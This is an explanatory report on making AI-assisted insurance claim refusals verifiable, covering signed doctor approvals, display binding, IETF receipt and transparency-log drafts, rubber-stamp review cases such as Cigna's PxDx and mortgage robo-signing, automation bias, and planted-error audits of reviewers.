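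Security keys usually have no screen, and the browser's prompt typically identifies the website making the request but not the decision being approved. WebAuthn once had two extensions for confirming transactions, but the second version of the standard dropped them (Yossif, 2026, *PSEA Token Profile*). EU law forbids a qualified signing device from altering the data or preventing the signer from seeing it before signing, but that rule applies to the device and doesn't prove what a separate screen showed.

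Display binding means including a hash of the displayed text in what the key signs. Thallapelly makes this mandatory in OASNT. The phone builds the text from the action by a fixed rule, shows it, and signs one hash of the action and another of the text. For the refusal, the text might be:

```
claim.refuse
claim: 20417
medical file: sha256:51ab...
outcome: refuse surgery
```

The claims system then recomputes both hashes from the action it is about to carry out. If the doctor approved a payment and someone then substituted the action hash of a refusal, the action hash would match but the display hash wouldn't, so the system would reject the approval. Schrock makes display binding optional in EMILIA, but an insurer's policy can require it. A checker can accept OASNT's display hash as the evidence.

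The same app displays the text and computes its hash, so a dishonest app could show one text and hash another. OASNT includes a field that reports whether the device is "clean", "compromised" or "unknown", but software on the device fills it in, and Thallapelly admits that a fully compromised phone may report itself clean. OASNT's highest assurance level is a better safeguard, because at that level the phone's platform also attests to the path from the software to the screen. An app can't get this level just by claiming it, because the checker must lower the claim to whatever level the key's enrolment supports.

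Schrock proposes two further defences for high-value decisions. The insurer can register the template that lays out the screen and include it in the policy hash, so that the doctor's signature also covers the layout. It can also send the main details to a second screen that another organisation controls, so that an attacker would have to falsify both screens. Neither defence would stop an insurer that also controls the second screen.

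Display binding suits payments much better than medical decisions. A payment's amount and recipient fit on a phone screen and are most of what the approver needs to know. The refusal depends on a file that may be hundreds of pages long, and the text above includes only a hash of it, which no doctor can check by eye. The insurer could include the model's whole recommendation in the displayed text, but it would need a separate viewer for the file that records which pages it displayed, and the patient would have to trust that viewer.

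Even a faithful display can go out of date. If the patient uploads the second scan after the doctor signs but before the letter goes out, every hash still matches. Thallapelly recommends that approvals expire within 120 seconds and warns that the system carrying out the action must recheck any fact that may have changed.

### Four drafts and no standard

In Yossif's PSEA, as in EMILIA, a hardware key signs a hash of one exact action after a PIN or biometric check. PSEA leaves the display problem and the signer's identity to others. Phones and some smartcards can produce a PSEA token, but standard security keys can't because they sign only their own fixed data structure.

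*Verified Human Root Attestation for Agent Delegation Chains and Audit Records* (Zagarella, 2026) describes a way to verify the person instead of the action. An issuer performs a biometric liveness check, which tests that a real person is present and not a photograph or recording, then signs a statement that an identified person passed. A nonce ties the statement to one event, such as the creation of a credential, and later records refer back to the statement. If that event is the doctor's morning login, a single face scan could support every refusal sent that day. To show that the doctor was present for a particular refusal, the insurer would need a separate scan and signed statement for each approval.

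| | EMILIA | OASNT | PSEA | Verified Human Root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Approval of one action | Approval of one action and, optionally, one web request | Approval of one action | A liveness check on an identified person |
| Signing key | Ideally a passkey or security key; weaker kinds carry a label | Phone key in secure hardware | Hardware key that requires a PIN or biometric | The issuer's key |
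| Display | Optional hash | Mandatory hash | Out of scope | Not covered |
| Who vouches for the name | The keeper of the approver list | The enrolment service | Out of scope | The issuer |
| Guard against reuse | Shared record of used approvals | Nonce that works once | Counter that only rises | Nonce for one event |

All four are individual drafts, not adopted standards. Anyone can submit one to the IETF, and a draft lapses after six months unless its author renews it. The PSEA version described here expires on December 11, 2026. Schrock had already reached the thirteenth version of EMILIA by mid-August, so an insurer that builds on any of the four drafts should expect changes.

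When PSEA came up on an IETF mailing list in June, Rich Salz of Akamai asked what community existed around it and concluded "none yet". Schrock replied that EMILIA had independently arrived at nearly the same design. PSEA's author, writing as Khalil-Yossif (2026) in *draft-yossif-psea-02 posted*, took this as a sign that the need is real and called the two drafts complementary. Two companies arriving at nearly the same design suggests that it is a natural one, but doesn't show that any insurer, regulator or court wants it.

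### Keys that several people can use

A doctor with too many files may give an assistant the security key and its PIN. The assistant's approvals would then carry the doctor's name and pass every check described above. A program on the doctor's computer that can reach a class B key could also sign approvals while the doctor is away. A security key requires a touch, which the program can't supply, but a doctor who taps whenever the key flashes would approve the program's requests too.

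Some proposals have claimed more than this allows. The Schrock draft of June 2026 said its receipt binds "a named, accountable human approver" to an action. By August, the draft claimed to bind only an enrolled key, and it left whoever keeps the list to connect that key to a person. OASNT's summary still says the key attests to approval by "a specific human", although its enrolment procedure mainly checks the device.

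Open delegation is better than letting an assistant use the doctor's key. The assistant gets a separate key, and the doctor signs a record of what the assistant may approve. Under EMILIA's rules, a doctor can't give an assistant more authority than the doctor has, and Schrock recommends at most two steps of delegation. The patient would at least learn that an assistant approved the refusal, and could ask whether the insurer's policy allowed it. Schrock's reference software doesn't support these delegation records yet.

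### Remedies and their cost to staff

A liveness check at each approval would make it much harder for an assistant to use the doctor's key, but a doctor who signs fifty refusals a day would have to submit to fifty face scans. Zagarella writes that "accountability must not cost surveillance" and keeps all biometric data out of the signed record. An outside checker sees an opaque reference to the person and can learn the name only under the organisation's disclosure rules. That protects the doctor from outsiders, but some system still has to scan the doctor's face, and an employer would be able to see from the times of the checks when the doctor was working.

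European data protection law treats biometric data used to identify people as especially sensitive and prohibits its use unless an exception applies. Employees' consent is a weak basis for an exception, because they may not feel free to refuse. In February 2024, Britain's data protection regulator ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record staff attendance. The regulator found that the company hadn't shown why it couldn't use less intrusive methods, such as ID cards. An insurer has a stronger reason to use biometrics than recording attendance, but it would also have to show why less intrusive methods weren't enough.

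A fingerprint check on the doctor's own security key is less intrusive. W3C requires the check to take place inside the authenticator, which sends the website a flag instead of the fingerprint. The insurer gets weaker evidence because it can't tell whose finger it was, but it also has no store of fingerprints to lose or misuse.

Privacy features can also work against the patient. Yubico's *Beyond the login* describes a preview feature that creates a different public key for each use, so that organisations can't track a person by comparing keys. This helps someone proving their age to a shop, but if the doctor's approvals all had unrelated keys, an outsider couldn't tell that one person had signed 400 refusals in a day unless a trusted party kept a list linking the keys.

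The insurer could instead require several approvers. In EMILIA, each approver signs a separate context, and all the contexts share a random value that prevents anyone from combining signatures from different requests. Someone who borrows one key then can't approve a refusal alone. Schrock concedes that this doesn't prevent collusion, coercion or one person enrolling under two names, so two doctors who work for the same insurer and have the same targets add less assurance than two independent doctors would. A second doctor whom the insurer neither employs nor enrols would give the patient better evidence than another scan of the first doctor's face, but the review would take up a second doctor's time.

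## Showing that the approval was a real review

A doctor can use the correct key, look at a screen that shows the correct text, and approve a refusal without reading the file. The signature would pass every check described so far. Two American cases show how this can happen on a large scale, though neither involved a language model.

### Signing without reading

In March 2023, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a system called PxDx at the health insurer Cigna. The system checked whether the test or treatment on each claim was one that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis, and if it wasn't, sent the claim to one of the company's doctors for refusal. According to internal documents, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors signed refusals in batches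 without opening the patients' files, and one former doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built the system to pay routine claims faster. Patients sued. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors approved a refusal only after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

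Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case. The patients' plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected Cigna's reading of that promise, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The court let two of the three claims proceed and dismissed the claim for the unpaid benefits. A judge assumes at this stage that the patients' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what the doctors did.

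Three of the six patients lost even the two surviving claims because they couldn't show that PxDx had handled their cases. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter and that no such letter existed for these three. The patients alleged that Cigna often hid the system's role but had no evidence. The other three patients are still waiting for a decision. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in August, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the court had set the trial for November 30, 2027.

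The other case comes from mortgage lending. In many US states, a lender must file a sworn statement from an employee who has checked the borrower's account before it can foreclose on a home. Signing such statements without checking anything became known as robo-signing. *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (HUD Office of Inspector General, 2012) reports on the US housing department's investigations of five large mortgage companies. A team leader at Ally Financial testified that he signed 400 statements a day, and up to 10,000 a month, without reviewing the supporting documents. At Wells Fargo, employees signed hundreds a day, and most checked only that their own names were typed correctly. A separate review of 21 Wells Fargo loans found that in all 21 cases, employees had signed without verifying the facts (HUD Office of Inspector General, 2012).

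The mortgage companies' safeguards failed as well. A notary was supposed to watch each person sign, but notaries at three of the companies routinely certified signatures they hadn't witnessed. Two companies gave employees titles such as "vice president" only so that they could sign. A digital certificate with that title would have been valid, and a notary's digital countersignature would have added no more assurance than the ink one did.

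### What the law asks of a reviewer

The EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that under Article 14 these overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override or stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

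These duties don't apply yet. According to National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. Even then, they may not cover the insurer's system. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but it doesn't mention private insurers' decisions on claims.

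EU data protection law already restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. DLA Piper notes that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has consistently said that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. An insurer therefore can't escape the restriction by having a doctor sign whatever the model recommends. British law similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement.

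California's regulations on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, are more specific. For the decisions they cover, a person counts as involved only if that person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. California's health code, which the court quoted in the Cigna case, goes further for medical claims by allowing only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to judge the clinical issues, to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

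None of these rules sets a minimum review time or describes a record that would prove a review took place. The court in the Cigna case came closest to setting a minimum when it wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm.

### What a reviewer needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates how EU institutions handle personal data, has made these general requirements practical. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) draws on research by Sterz and colleagues, who identified four conditions for effective oversight. Reviewers need a way to override the system, the information to judge its output, the freedom to disagree with it, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS adds that reviewers also need enough time and, for specialised decisions, expert knowledge.

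EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is more concrete. It is a self-assessment for EU institutions, not a test of legal compliance, but an insurer could adopt most of it:

- **Information:** a plain-language reason for each recommendation, with a score for how confident the system is.
- **Competence:** training on known failures, and periodic tests of how reviewers decide without the system.
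- **Time:** a maximum number of cases per shift, with no other tasks during the review.
- **Authority:** a written right to override any recommendation, and a right to halt the whole system without reprisal.

Giving reviewers formal authority does not ensure a real review. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but EDPS reports that they had too much work and too little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated demands for repayment, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because management set volume targets.

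The insurer can document most of these conditions with ordinary records, such as the doctor's licence, the work schedule and the override policy. Those records would show that the doctor had a fair chance to review the file, but not that the doctor reviewed it.

### How recommendations sway reviewers

Even a reviewer with enough time and authority may accept a wrong recommendation because a machine produced it. Researchers call this automation bias, and EDPS describes several experiments on it.

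In a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, sometimes with a recommendation from a machine-learning system. Their choices became significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation. A model's written reasons may therefore not help an insurer's doctor catch its mistakes. But Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations can reduce overreliance, particularly when the task is hard and the explanation is simple.

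The experiment most relevant to the insurer is a 2025 study by Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some received no AI recommendations, and the rest received them from a system that either was or was not designed to reduce bias. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A doctor on the insurer's payroll may likewise accept a doubtful refusal because it saves the employer money, whether or not the doctor trusts the AI.

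These studies don't measure how often doctors would miss errors by a 2026 language model in a long medical file. Better models make fewer errors, but that could make reviewers less alert, as EDPS notes that vigilance tends to decline when a system rarely fails. Reviewers in the field agree with their systems very often. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases.

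In some radiology departments, doctors record their own judgment before they see the system's, a remedy that also produces useful evidence. The insurer could ask its doctor to sign a provisional decision on the file, get a timestamp token for it, and only then reveal the model's recommendation. If the two differ, the doctor would have to explain any change of mind. This roughly preserves the doctor's independence, provided that nobody reveals the recommendation through another channel, but it uses up much of the time the insurer hoped to save.

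### Evidence of engagement

The insurer can record many signs that the doctor worked on the file, and somebody can fake each of them:

| Evidence | What it can show | How to fake it | What the doctor gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals per day | That careful review was impossible | Spread them over several doctors' keys, or leave some out | Little beyond the pace of work |
| Time on the case | That the doctor spent too little time | Leave the file open during lunch | A record of breaks and slow days |
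| Documents opened | That the doctor never opened a crucial page | Scroll through, or use a script | A record of every click |
| Written reasons | That the writer knew details of the case | Have a model write them | Little, though they contain the patient's data |
| Override rate | That the doctor sometimes disagrees | Override trivial or random cases | A record of disagreements with the employer |
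| Planted errors | How often the doctor catches errors of that kind | Plant easy ones, or warn the doctor | A personal error rate |

The number of approvals is the least intrusive of these, and it can be damning. ProPublica reports that one Cigna doctor refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Those months had 41 weekdays, so even if the doctor had done nothing else for eight hours on each of them, he or she would have had less than ten seconds per claim. This calculation requires only a complete list of approvals and a way to tell which ones came from the same doctor, without monitoring the doctor's screen. By the same method, the Ally team leader had at most 72 seconds for each sworn statement in an eight-hour day.

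A low daily case count proves much less than a high one, because a doctor with ten cases a day can still sign them unread. Time logs have the same weakness. A log of six minutes shows that the doctor didn't read a 300-page file in full, but a log of an hour shows only that the file was open that long. If the insurer imposes a minimum time, a hurried doctor will open the file, do something else and come back to sign.

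A log of the documents a doctor opened is more informative when a document is missing from it. If the patient's dispute depends on the second scan and the log shows that the doctor never opened it, the insurer will struggle to defend the review. But the insurer keeps the log, so the log needs an outside timestamp, as the insurer's other records do. More detailed monitoring, such as a camera that tracks the doctor's eyes, would be harder to fake but much more intrusive, and it still wouldn't show whether the doctor understood the scan.

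Written reasons used to be better evidence of a real review, because writing a specific paragraph took some knowledge of the case. A language model can now write one for every file in seconds. Reasons still have value because they contain claims others can check. If a doctor writes that the March scan shows no nerve damage, but the scan shows extensive damage, the patient has evidence of a careless review or a serious misjudgment.

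DLA Piper points out that almost no overrides may mean either that the system is excellent or that people rely on it too much. Higher override rates can be misread too. Suppose the model is wrong on 200 of 10,000 claims. A perfect reviewer would override those 200, or 2 percent. A reviewer who overrides 2 percent of claims at random would have the same rate but catch about four of the errors. To tell the two reviewers apart, someone has to check whether their overrides were right.

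Successful appeals reveal only some of the errors. ProPublica found that Cigna expected just 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal. The EDPS suggests auditing a fixed share of decisions, such as 10 percent, including positive and negative outcomes. An independent doctor who reviews such a sample without seeing the first doctor's decision would find errors that patients never contest.

### Planting errors

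Airports test baggage screeners with software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of real luggage at unpredictable times and shows the screeners afterwards whether they caught them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends using simulated anomalies to test people who oversee automated decisions, as long as the tests don't affect real individuals or make the reviewers worse at their work.

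For the insurer, an auditor could create fictional patients whose claims plainly deserve payment, attach recommendations to refuse, and mix them into the doctor's ordinary work. Suppose the auditor plants 60 such errors and the doctor catches them all. By the spot-check formula, a doctor with a true miss rate of 4.9 percent would still have a 5 percent chance of catching all 60, if each case is independent. The auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the doctor misses no more than about 5 percent of such errors. If the doctor misses three of the 60, the upper limit rises to about 12 percent. To lower that limit to 1 percent, the doctor would have to catch 299 out of 299.

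If one file in 50 is a test and the doctor handles 50 files a day, 60 tests take 60 working days and 299 take more than a year. The insurer could get results sooner by pooling its doctors, but a pooled result can hide a careless individual. If ten doctors each catch all six of their planted errors, the group's miss rate is below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. For each doctor alone, catching six out of six rules out only miss rates above 39 percent. Someone has to score each doctor separately to learn about individuals, and the insurer could use those scores for discipline. The auditor could keep the scores and tell the insurer only whether each doctor met an agreed standard.

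The percentages apply only to errors like the planted ones. If an auditor attaches a knee patient's recommendation to a heart patient's file, almost every reviewer will notice. Real mistakes may be subtler, such as an outdated policy rule or a misread scan. They may also be impossible to detect from the file, as when the second scan never reached it. Competent doctors would disagree on the right answer for many medical claims, so the auditor needs several independent doctors to agree that a planted recommendation is wrong.

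The test also has to count unnecessary overrides, since a doctor who rejects every recommendation catches every planted error. The list of planted cases has to stay secret while the doctor works, but the auditor can publish a commitment to it beforehand and reveal it once the doctor has signed all the decisions. This prevents anyone from relabelling a missed error as an ordinary case, or the reverse. The insurer could still warn the doctor if its own staff inserted the cases, so the auditor should submit them through the same channel as real claims. The auditor also has to remove the fictional claims from the system before any letter goes out.

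### From the process to one patient's file

These results, like a spot check of a provider's outputs, can support a claim about the insurer's reviews in general, but not about one file. A doctor who reads 98 percent of files carefully and signs the rest unread has about a 30 percent chance of catching all 60 planted errors. That doctor would still sign 200 out of 10,000 real files unread, and the test results would not show whether the patient's file was among them.

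The general miss rate may also be too reassuring for someone who has complained. Suppose the model wrongly recommends refusal in 400 of 10,000 claims and the doctor misses 5 percent of these errors. Then 20 claims, or 0.2 percent of the total, are wrongly refused. But patients with good claims probably dispute refusals more often than patients with weak ones, so wrongful refusals are likely to make up a larger share of the disputed cases.

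Evidence about the particular file doesn't prove that the doctor really reviewed it. The doctor may have opened every page and spent twenty minutes on the file while thinking about something else. Even an honest doctor may not know how much the model's recommendation influenced the decision. A signed statement such as "I read the full file and agree" is still only testimony. A court can question the doctor, but after eighteen months and thousands of other files, the doctor may remember nothing beyond the written reasons.

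A fresh review may help the patient more than any reconstruction of the old one. ProPublica describes a case in which Cigna used PxDx to refuse a customer's claim for a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. An outside doctor then read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. An independent doctor could review the surgery claim in the same way, as long as the insurer has kept the exact file the first doctor had. The new review would show whether the refusal was right, but not whether the first doctor had really reviewed the claim.

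### Who answers for the signature

Supporters of signed approvals can reply that they don't need to prove what a doctor was thinking. A named doctor who signs "I read the full file" takes responsibility for the refusal, and has made a false statement if they didn't read it. The mortgage cases support this argument. The signers had sworn to personal knowledge they didn't have, which helped investigators show that the companies' paperwork was improper. In February 2012, the Justice Department and 49 state attorneys general announced a $25 billion settlement with the five companies.

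The settlement also required signers to review reliable evidence before swearing to anything, and to certify that they had received training. An employee could sign that certificate as carelessly as the old statements. A more useful provision created an outside monitor to check whether the companies complied.

Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. EDPS warns against scapegoating reviewers for failures in the system around them. Cigna's doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. National Mortgage News' *HUD Audits Detail 'Robo' Behavior on FHA Loans* reports that managers at Bank of America and Wells Fargo heavily pressured staff to handle documents faster. If the record of the refusal contains only the doctor's signature, the doctor will take the blame for a pace that the insurer set.

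The insurer should therefore sign its own statement for each shift. The statement would give the number of cases assigned to the doctor, the time allowed, the documents available, the doctor's right to override the model, and any bonus or ranking that depended on speed. The doctor's approval could include the hash of this statement, so that the insurer couldn't rewrite it later. If the statement listed 20 cases and the log contained 400 approvals from the doctor's key for that shift, the patient would have evidence against the insurer as well as the doctor.

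## Joining the claims in one record and publishing it

The insurer can combine a valid receipt from the model, valid timestamp tokens and a valid approval from the doctor into a false account of the refusal. Engineers call this splicing. Suppose the model ran twice on the patient's file and recommended paying the first time and refusing the second. The doctor saw the first answer and signed "I agree with the recommendation on claim 20417". If the insurer attaches that approval to the second answer, every signature will still pass verification.

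The doctor could also sign a batch of approvals in the morning, and the insurer's software could attach them to decisions the model writes that afternoon. Or an engineer could test claims-review 4.2 on old files with an experimental prompt, and the insurer could later present a receipt from that test as the record of the real decision.

### The links that stop splicing

The approval must contain the hash of the recommendation, as it did in the EMILIA example. That hash isn't enough on its own, because the single word "refuse" has the same hash for every patient and a test run can produce the same text as a live one. The doctor must therefore also use their key to sign the hash of the model's receipt, which differs for every run because each receipt has its own random number.

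This link also proves the order of events without a clock. Nobody can know the receipt's hash before the receipt exists, so an approval that contains the hash must be newer than the receipt. If the approval also contains the hash of the receipt's timestamp token, the doctor must have signed after the authority issued that token at 14:02:41. If the approval then gets its own token at 14:21:34, the doctor signed in the 18 minutes and 53 seconds between the two tokens, and can't have spent longer than that considering the recommendation.

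The patient's expert also has to open the request and confirm that it contains the medical file whose hash the doctor signed. Without this check, the expert can't rule out that the doctor read the complete file while the model received one missing the second scan.

An AIR receipt can mark a test run with the label "evaluation", but the software sets this label itself, so it helps catch only honest mistakes. Tsyrulnikov tells checkers never to count the other value, "production", in a receipt's favour, and notes that an IETF group removed a similar self-declared security level from an earlier standard. A nonce protects better against someone deliberately swapping in a test receipt. If an outside service issues one nonce for claim 20417 and one exact request, a receipt from an unrelated test won't contain it.

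### A place for the human approval

The approval can't go inside the AIR receipt, because the software signs the receipt before the doctor has seen the answer, and checkers reject extra fields. Other formats have a place for an approval but don't define what goes there. *Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records* (Schrock, 2026) lists eleven such documents, mostly proposed record formats for AI agents. One has a field for a human override, and another requires a "signed grant" in a format that nobody has defined yet.

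Schrock's draft, dated July 2026, defines how to fill all eleven gaps in the same way. A record can either contain the approval itself or refer to it by its hash. Five requirements apply in both cases:

1. A field that merely states that a human approved doesn't count as evidence. The checker needs the approval itself, and must match its hash or verify its signatures.
2. The approval and the record must concern the same action. If they don't, the link is invalid, not just weaker.
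3. The checker must report separately whether the signatures are valid and whether it trusts the issuer of the approval.
4. If the approval is missing, the checker must treat the human authorisation as unproven.
5. If a record contains both an approval and a hash of one, the two must match, or neither counts.

The second requirement is the defence against splicing, but it compares actions rather than model runs. Two runs that both end in "refuse claim 20417" could lead to the same action, so the insurer still has to include the receipt's hash in the action's parameters.

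Schrock also distinguishes a doctor's refusal to approve from a missing approval. A signed rejection is evidence that the doctor disagreed, but a missing approval proves little because it may be stored elsewhere. A regulator could turn the absence into evidence by searching named sources and signing a statement of where and when it searched and that it found nothing.

Schrock also designed EMILIA, which supplies the draft's built-in types, although the draft allows others. The draft lists eleven documents, but that doesn't mean their authors agree. It expires on January 4, 2027, unless Schrock renews it.

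### Signed answers from an ordinary API

An insurer that reaches a commercial model through the provider's API probably can't get an AIR receipt, because the leading providers don't offer the trusted hardware the receipt depends on. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes an attestation that a provider could add to an existing service. The insurer's software asks for the attestation in its request, and the provider returns its usual answer with one added signed field that contains separate hashes of the request and the answer. If the software marks the attestation as required, a provider that can't supply one should return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

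AEX puts the request into a standard format before hashing it, so a gateway that changes the spacing or the order of the fields doesn't break the match. The insurer chooses whether the hash covers the whole request, everything except certain fields, or only certain fields. If it covers only certain fields, the hash also covers which of them were absent, so nobody between the insurer and the provider can add a missing one unnoticed.

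Many services stream an answer, sending it in pieces as the model writes. AEX links the pieces in a chain, which in simplified form is:

chain₀ = hash(request)

chainᵢ = hash(chainᵢ₋₁, hash(i, pieceᵢ))

The provider signs the last value in the chain and sends the signature with the final piece. Anyone who removes, adds, changes or reorders a piece changes that value. The provider can also sign checkpoints along the way, so the insurer's software can identify which part of the answer is genuine if the connection breaks. If the insurer kept only the first half of an answer, it would lack the final signature, and a checker would report the answer as cut short.

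Requests often pass through other companies' software, called relays, which may add instructions or remove personal data. Under AEX, each relay signs the hashes of the request it received and the one it passed on. A relay that rewrites the answer does the same for the answer. In that case AEX forbids checkpoints, because a signature on part of the original doesn't cover the new version. The patient's expert can see which relay made a change, but not necessarily what it changed or whether the change was reasonable.

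AEX doesn't prove which model ran, and it can't rule out hidden prompts. Like other receipts signed by the provider, it is better evidence against the insurer than against the provider. Guan tested a prototype on one machine with a simulated provider. The median time to check an answer ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds across five set-ups, so the cryptography added little delay, but the test doesn't show how AEX would perform with a real service.

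### The complete record

The insurer can now assemble everything in one record. The byte counts below are rough estimates.

| Field | Content | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Insurer, claim 20417, random record number | 80 |
| Start | Nonce, claim number, request hash and the time 14:02:10, signed by the outside service | 200 |
| Manifest | Hash of the signed manifest for claims-review 4.2 | 32 |
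| Model receipt | AIR receipt with the nonce and the hashes of the request and answer | 700 |
| Run details | Seed rule, batch size, GPU type, software versions | 150 |
| Hardware reports | Reports from the processor and GPU, with certificates | 15,000 |
| Receipt time | Timestamp token for the model receipt, 14:02:41 | 4,000 |
| Approval | Hashes of the file, recommendation, model receipt and its token, signed with the key of doctor-118 | 1,500 |
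| Approval time | Timestamp token for the approval, 14:21:34 | 4,000 |
| Workload | Hash of the insurer's statement about the doctor's shift | 32 |
| Letter | Hash of the refusal letter | 32 |
| Certificate status | Signed replies from that day showing that the certificates were still valid | 3,000 |
| Salt | Random value that hides the record's contents when the insurer publishes its hash | 32 |
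| Insurer's signature | Signature over all the fields above, with a certificate | 1,600 |
| Log receipt | Proof that a log of a million entries includes the record | 900 |

Each record is about 31,000 bytes, and nearly half of that is hardware reports. Many receipts can share one processor report, so if the insurer stores the hardware reports once and refers to them by hash, each record shrinks to about 16,000 bytes, and a million records take 16 GB. A full cryptographic proof from Sable would add about 135 MiB to a single record.

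The certificate status field comes from *Cryptographic Provenance for AI Outputs* (Sokolov, 2026). It stores the certificate authority's reply at the time of signing so that a later checker doesn't have to ask again. Sokolov's format also allows a second signature designed to resist quantum computers. That signature takes about 3,300 bytes, compared with 256 for a common older type, but the extra space is worth it if the insurer must defend its records decades from now.

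The record contains only hashes of the medical file, prompt and answer, so the insurer has to keep the exact originals separately.

### Publishing the record

A record that only the insurer holds can disappear. Publication makes that harder, and SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) provides a general way to do it. Birkholz and colleagues specify it in RFC 9943, which the IETF published in June 2026. It is a Proposed Standard with the organisation's agreement behind it, whereas the AIR and EMILIA formats are still individual drafts. Its examples concern software, but its logs can accept statements about anything. Publishing the record takes four steps:

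1. The insurer signs a statement whose header identifies the insurer and the case. The body can be a hash of the record instead of the record itself.
2. The log service identifies the sender, verifies the signature and applies its registration policy, which might require a certificate from a recognised authority.
3. The service adds the statement to its log.
4. The service returns an inclusion receipt, which anyone can check offline. The receipt may arrive later, but the service must never release it before the statement is in the log.

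The service also has to log its registration policy and the list of keys it trusts, so that an auditor can check whether it followed the rules in force at the time.

An AIR receipt doesn't have the header that SCITT requires, so Tsyrulnikov suggests putting the receipt in the body of a signed statement. The insurer should log this statement as soon as the model has finished, and log the complete record after the doctor has signed. If the doctor rejects the recommendation, the log will contain a model receipt with no matching decision, which an auditor can ask about.

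The insurer can correct a mistake in a registered statement by adding a new statement, but it can't remove the old one. The order of entries in the log may differ from the order of signing, so the expert still needs the hashes and timestamp tokens. If a thief steals the service's signing key, Birkholz and colleagues allow the service to roll its log back to a point before the theft. This is a good reason to register each record with two services, which the standard permits.

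### Records that never reach the log

A log can't reveal a record that nobody submitted. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers may submit only some of their statements. Chueayen (2026), in *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*, makes the same point about receipts and concludes that somebody must compare them with a record the issuer doesn't produce.

Numbering receipts in sequence helps a little, because a gap suggests that one is missing. However, the AIR counter restarts whenever the software does, and a program designed to deceive can write any number. An insurer can also drop the newest receipts without leaving a gap. Chueayen's format lets each receipt include a hash of the previous one, which exposes later changes to the sequence, but the issuer can still leave a decision out from the start. The outside nonce service's count of attempts is much better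 evidence, because an auditor can compare it with the number of runs in the log.

A law or contract could give the insurer a reason to log its decisions by making a refusal invalid without an inclusion receipt, much as Chrome rejects certificates that aren't in public logs. A regulator could then compare the log with hospitals' records of unpaid claims. The rule wouldn't expose model runs that the insurer discarded, because nobody outside the company receives a letter about them.

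Patients can also do some checking. The insurer would send the inclusion receipt with the refusal letter, and the patient's app would verify it and report a missing or invalid receipt. Suppose the insurer leaves 100 refusals out of the log and 5 percent of patients check. By the spot-check formula, the chance that at least one of the 100 notices is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 percent. If only 1 percent check, it falls to 63 percent. But if the insurer leaves out a single refusal, at the 5 percent rate the omission has a 95 percent chance of going unnoticed.

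For refusal letters, the best remedy is probably mandatory submission and checks by patients, since every refusal goes to someone with a reason to care. Detecting hidden runs requires a witness, and *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service that receives an AI agent's action sign the receipt, so that neither the agent nor its operator can forge one. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) similarly proposes that the user, the agent and the outside service each keep records, linked by shared identifiers, for an auditor to compare. That version of the draft expired on November 19, 2026.

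The provider is the natural witness for the insurer, because it receives every request and could sign a daily count of them. The insurer would then need the provider's help to hide four favourable answers. An insurer that runs the model on its own machines has no such witness.

### Hashes that anyone can guess

A short decision is as easy to guess from its plain hash in a log as from its hash in a receipt. Claim numbers are also easy to guess, because an ordinary computer can hash every six-digit number in about a second.

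The remedy is again to mix in a secret random value, known as a salt:

published value = SHA-256(salt, record)

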